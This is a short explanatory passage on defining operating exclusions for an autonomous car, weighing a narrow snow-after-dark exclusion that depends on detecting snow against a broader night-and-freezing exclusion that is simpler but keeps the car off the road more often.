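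Excluding a combined condition means the detector needs no threshold for it, but this option depends more than any other on recognising the condition. A car can stay parked if snow is forecast after dark. If snow starts unexpectedly, the car has to detect it, and is driving in a condition nobody has verified it for until it stops or hands over control. A broader exclusion, such as all driving after dark in freezing temperatures, is easier to apply because it requires only a clock and a thermometer, but it would also keep the car off the road on many clear winter nights.
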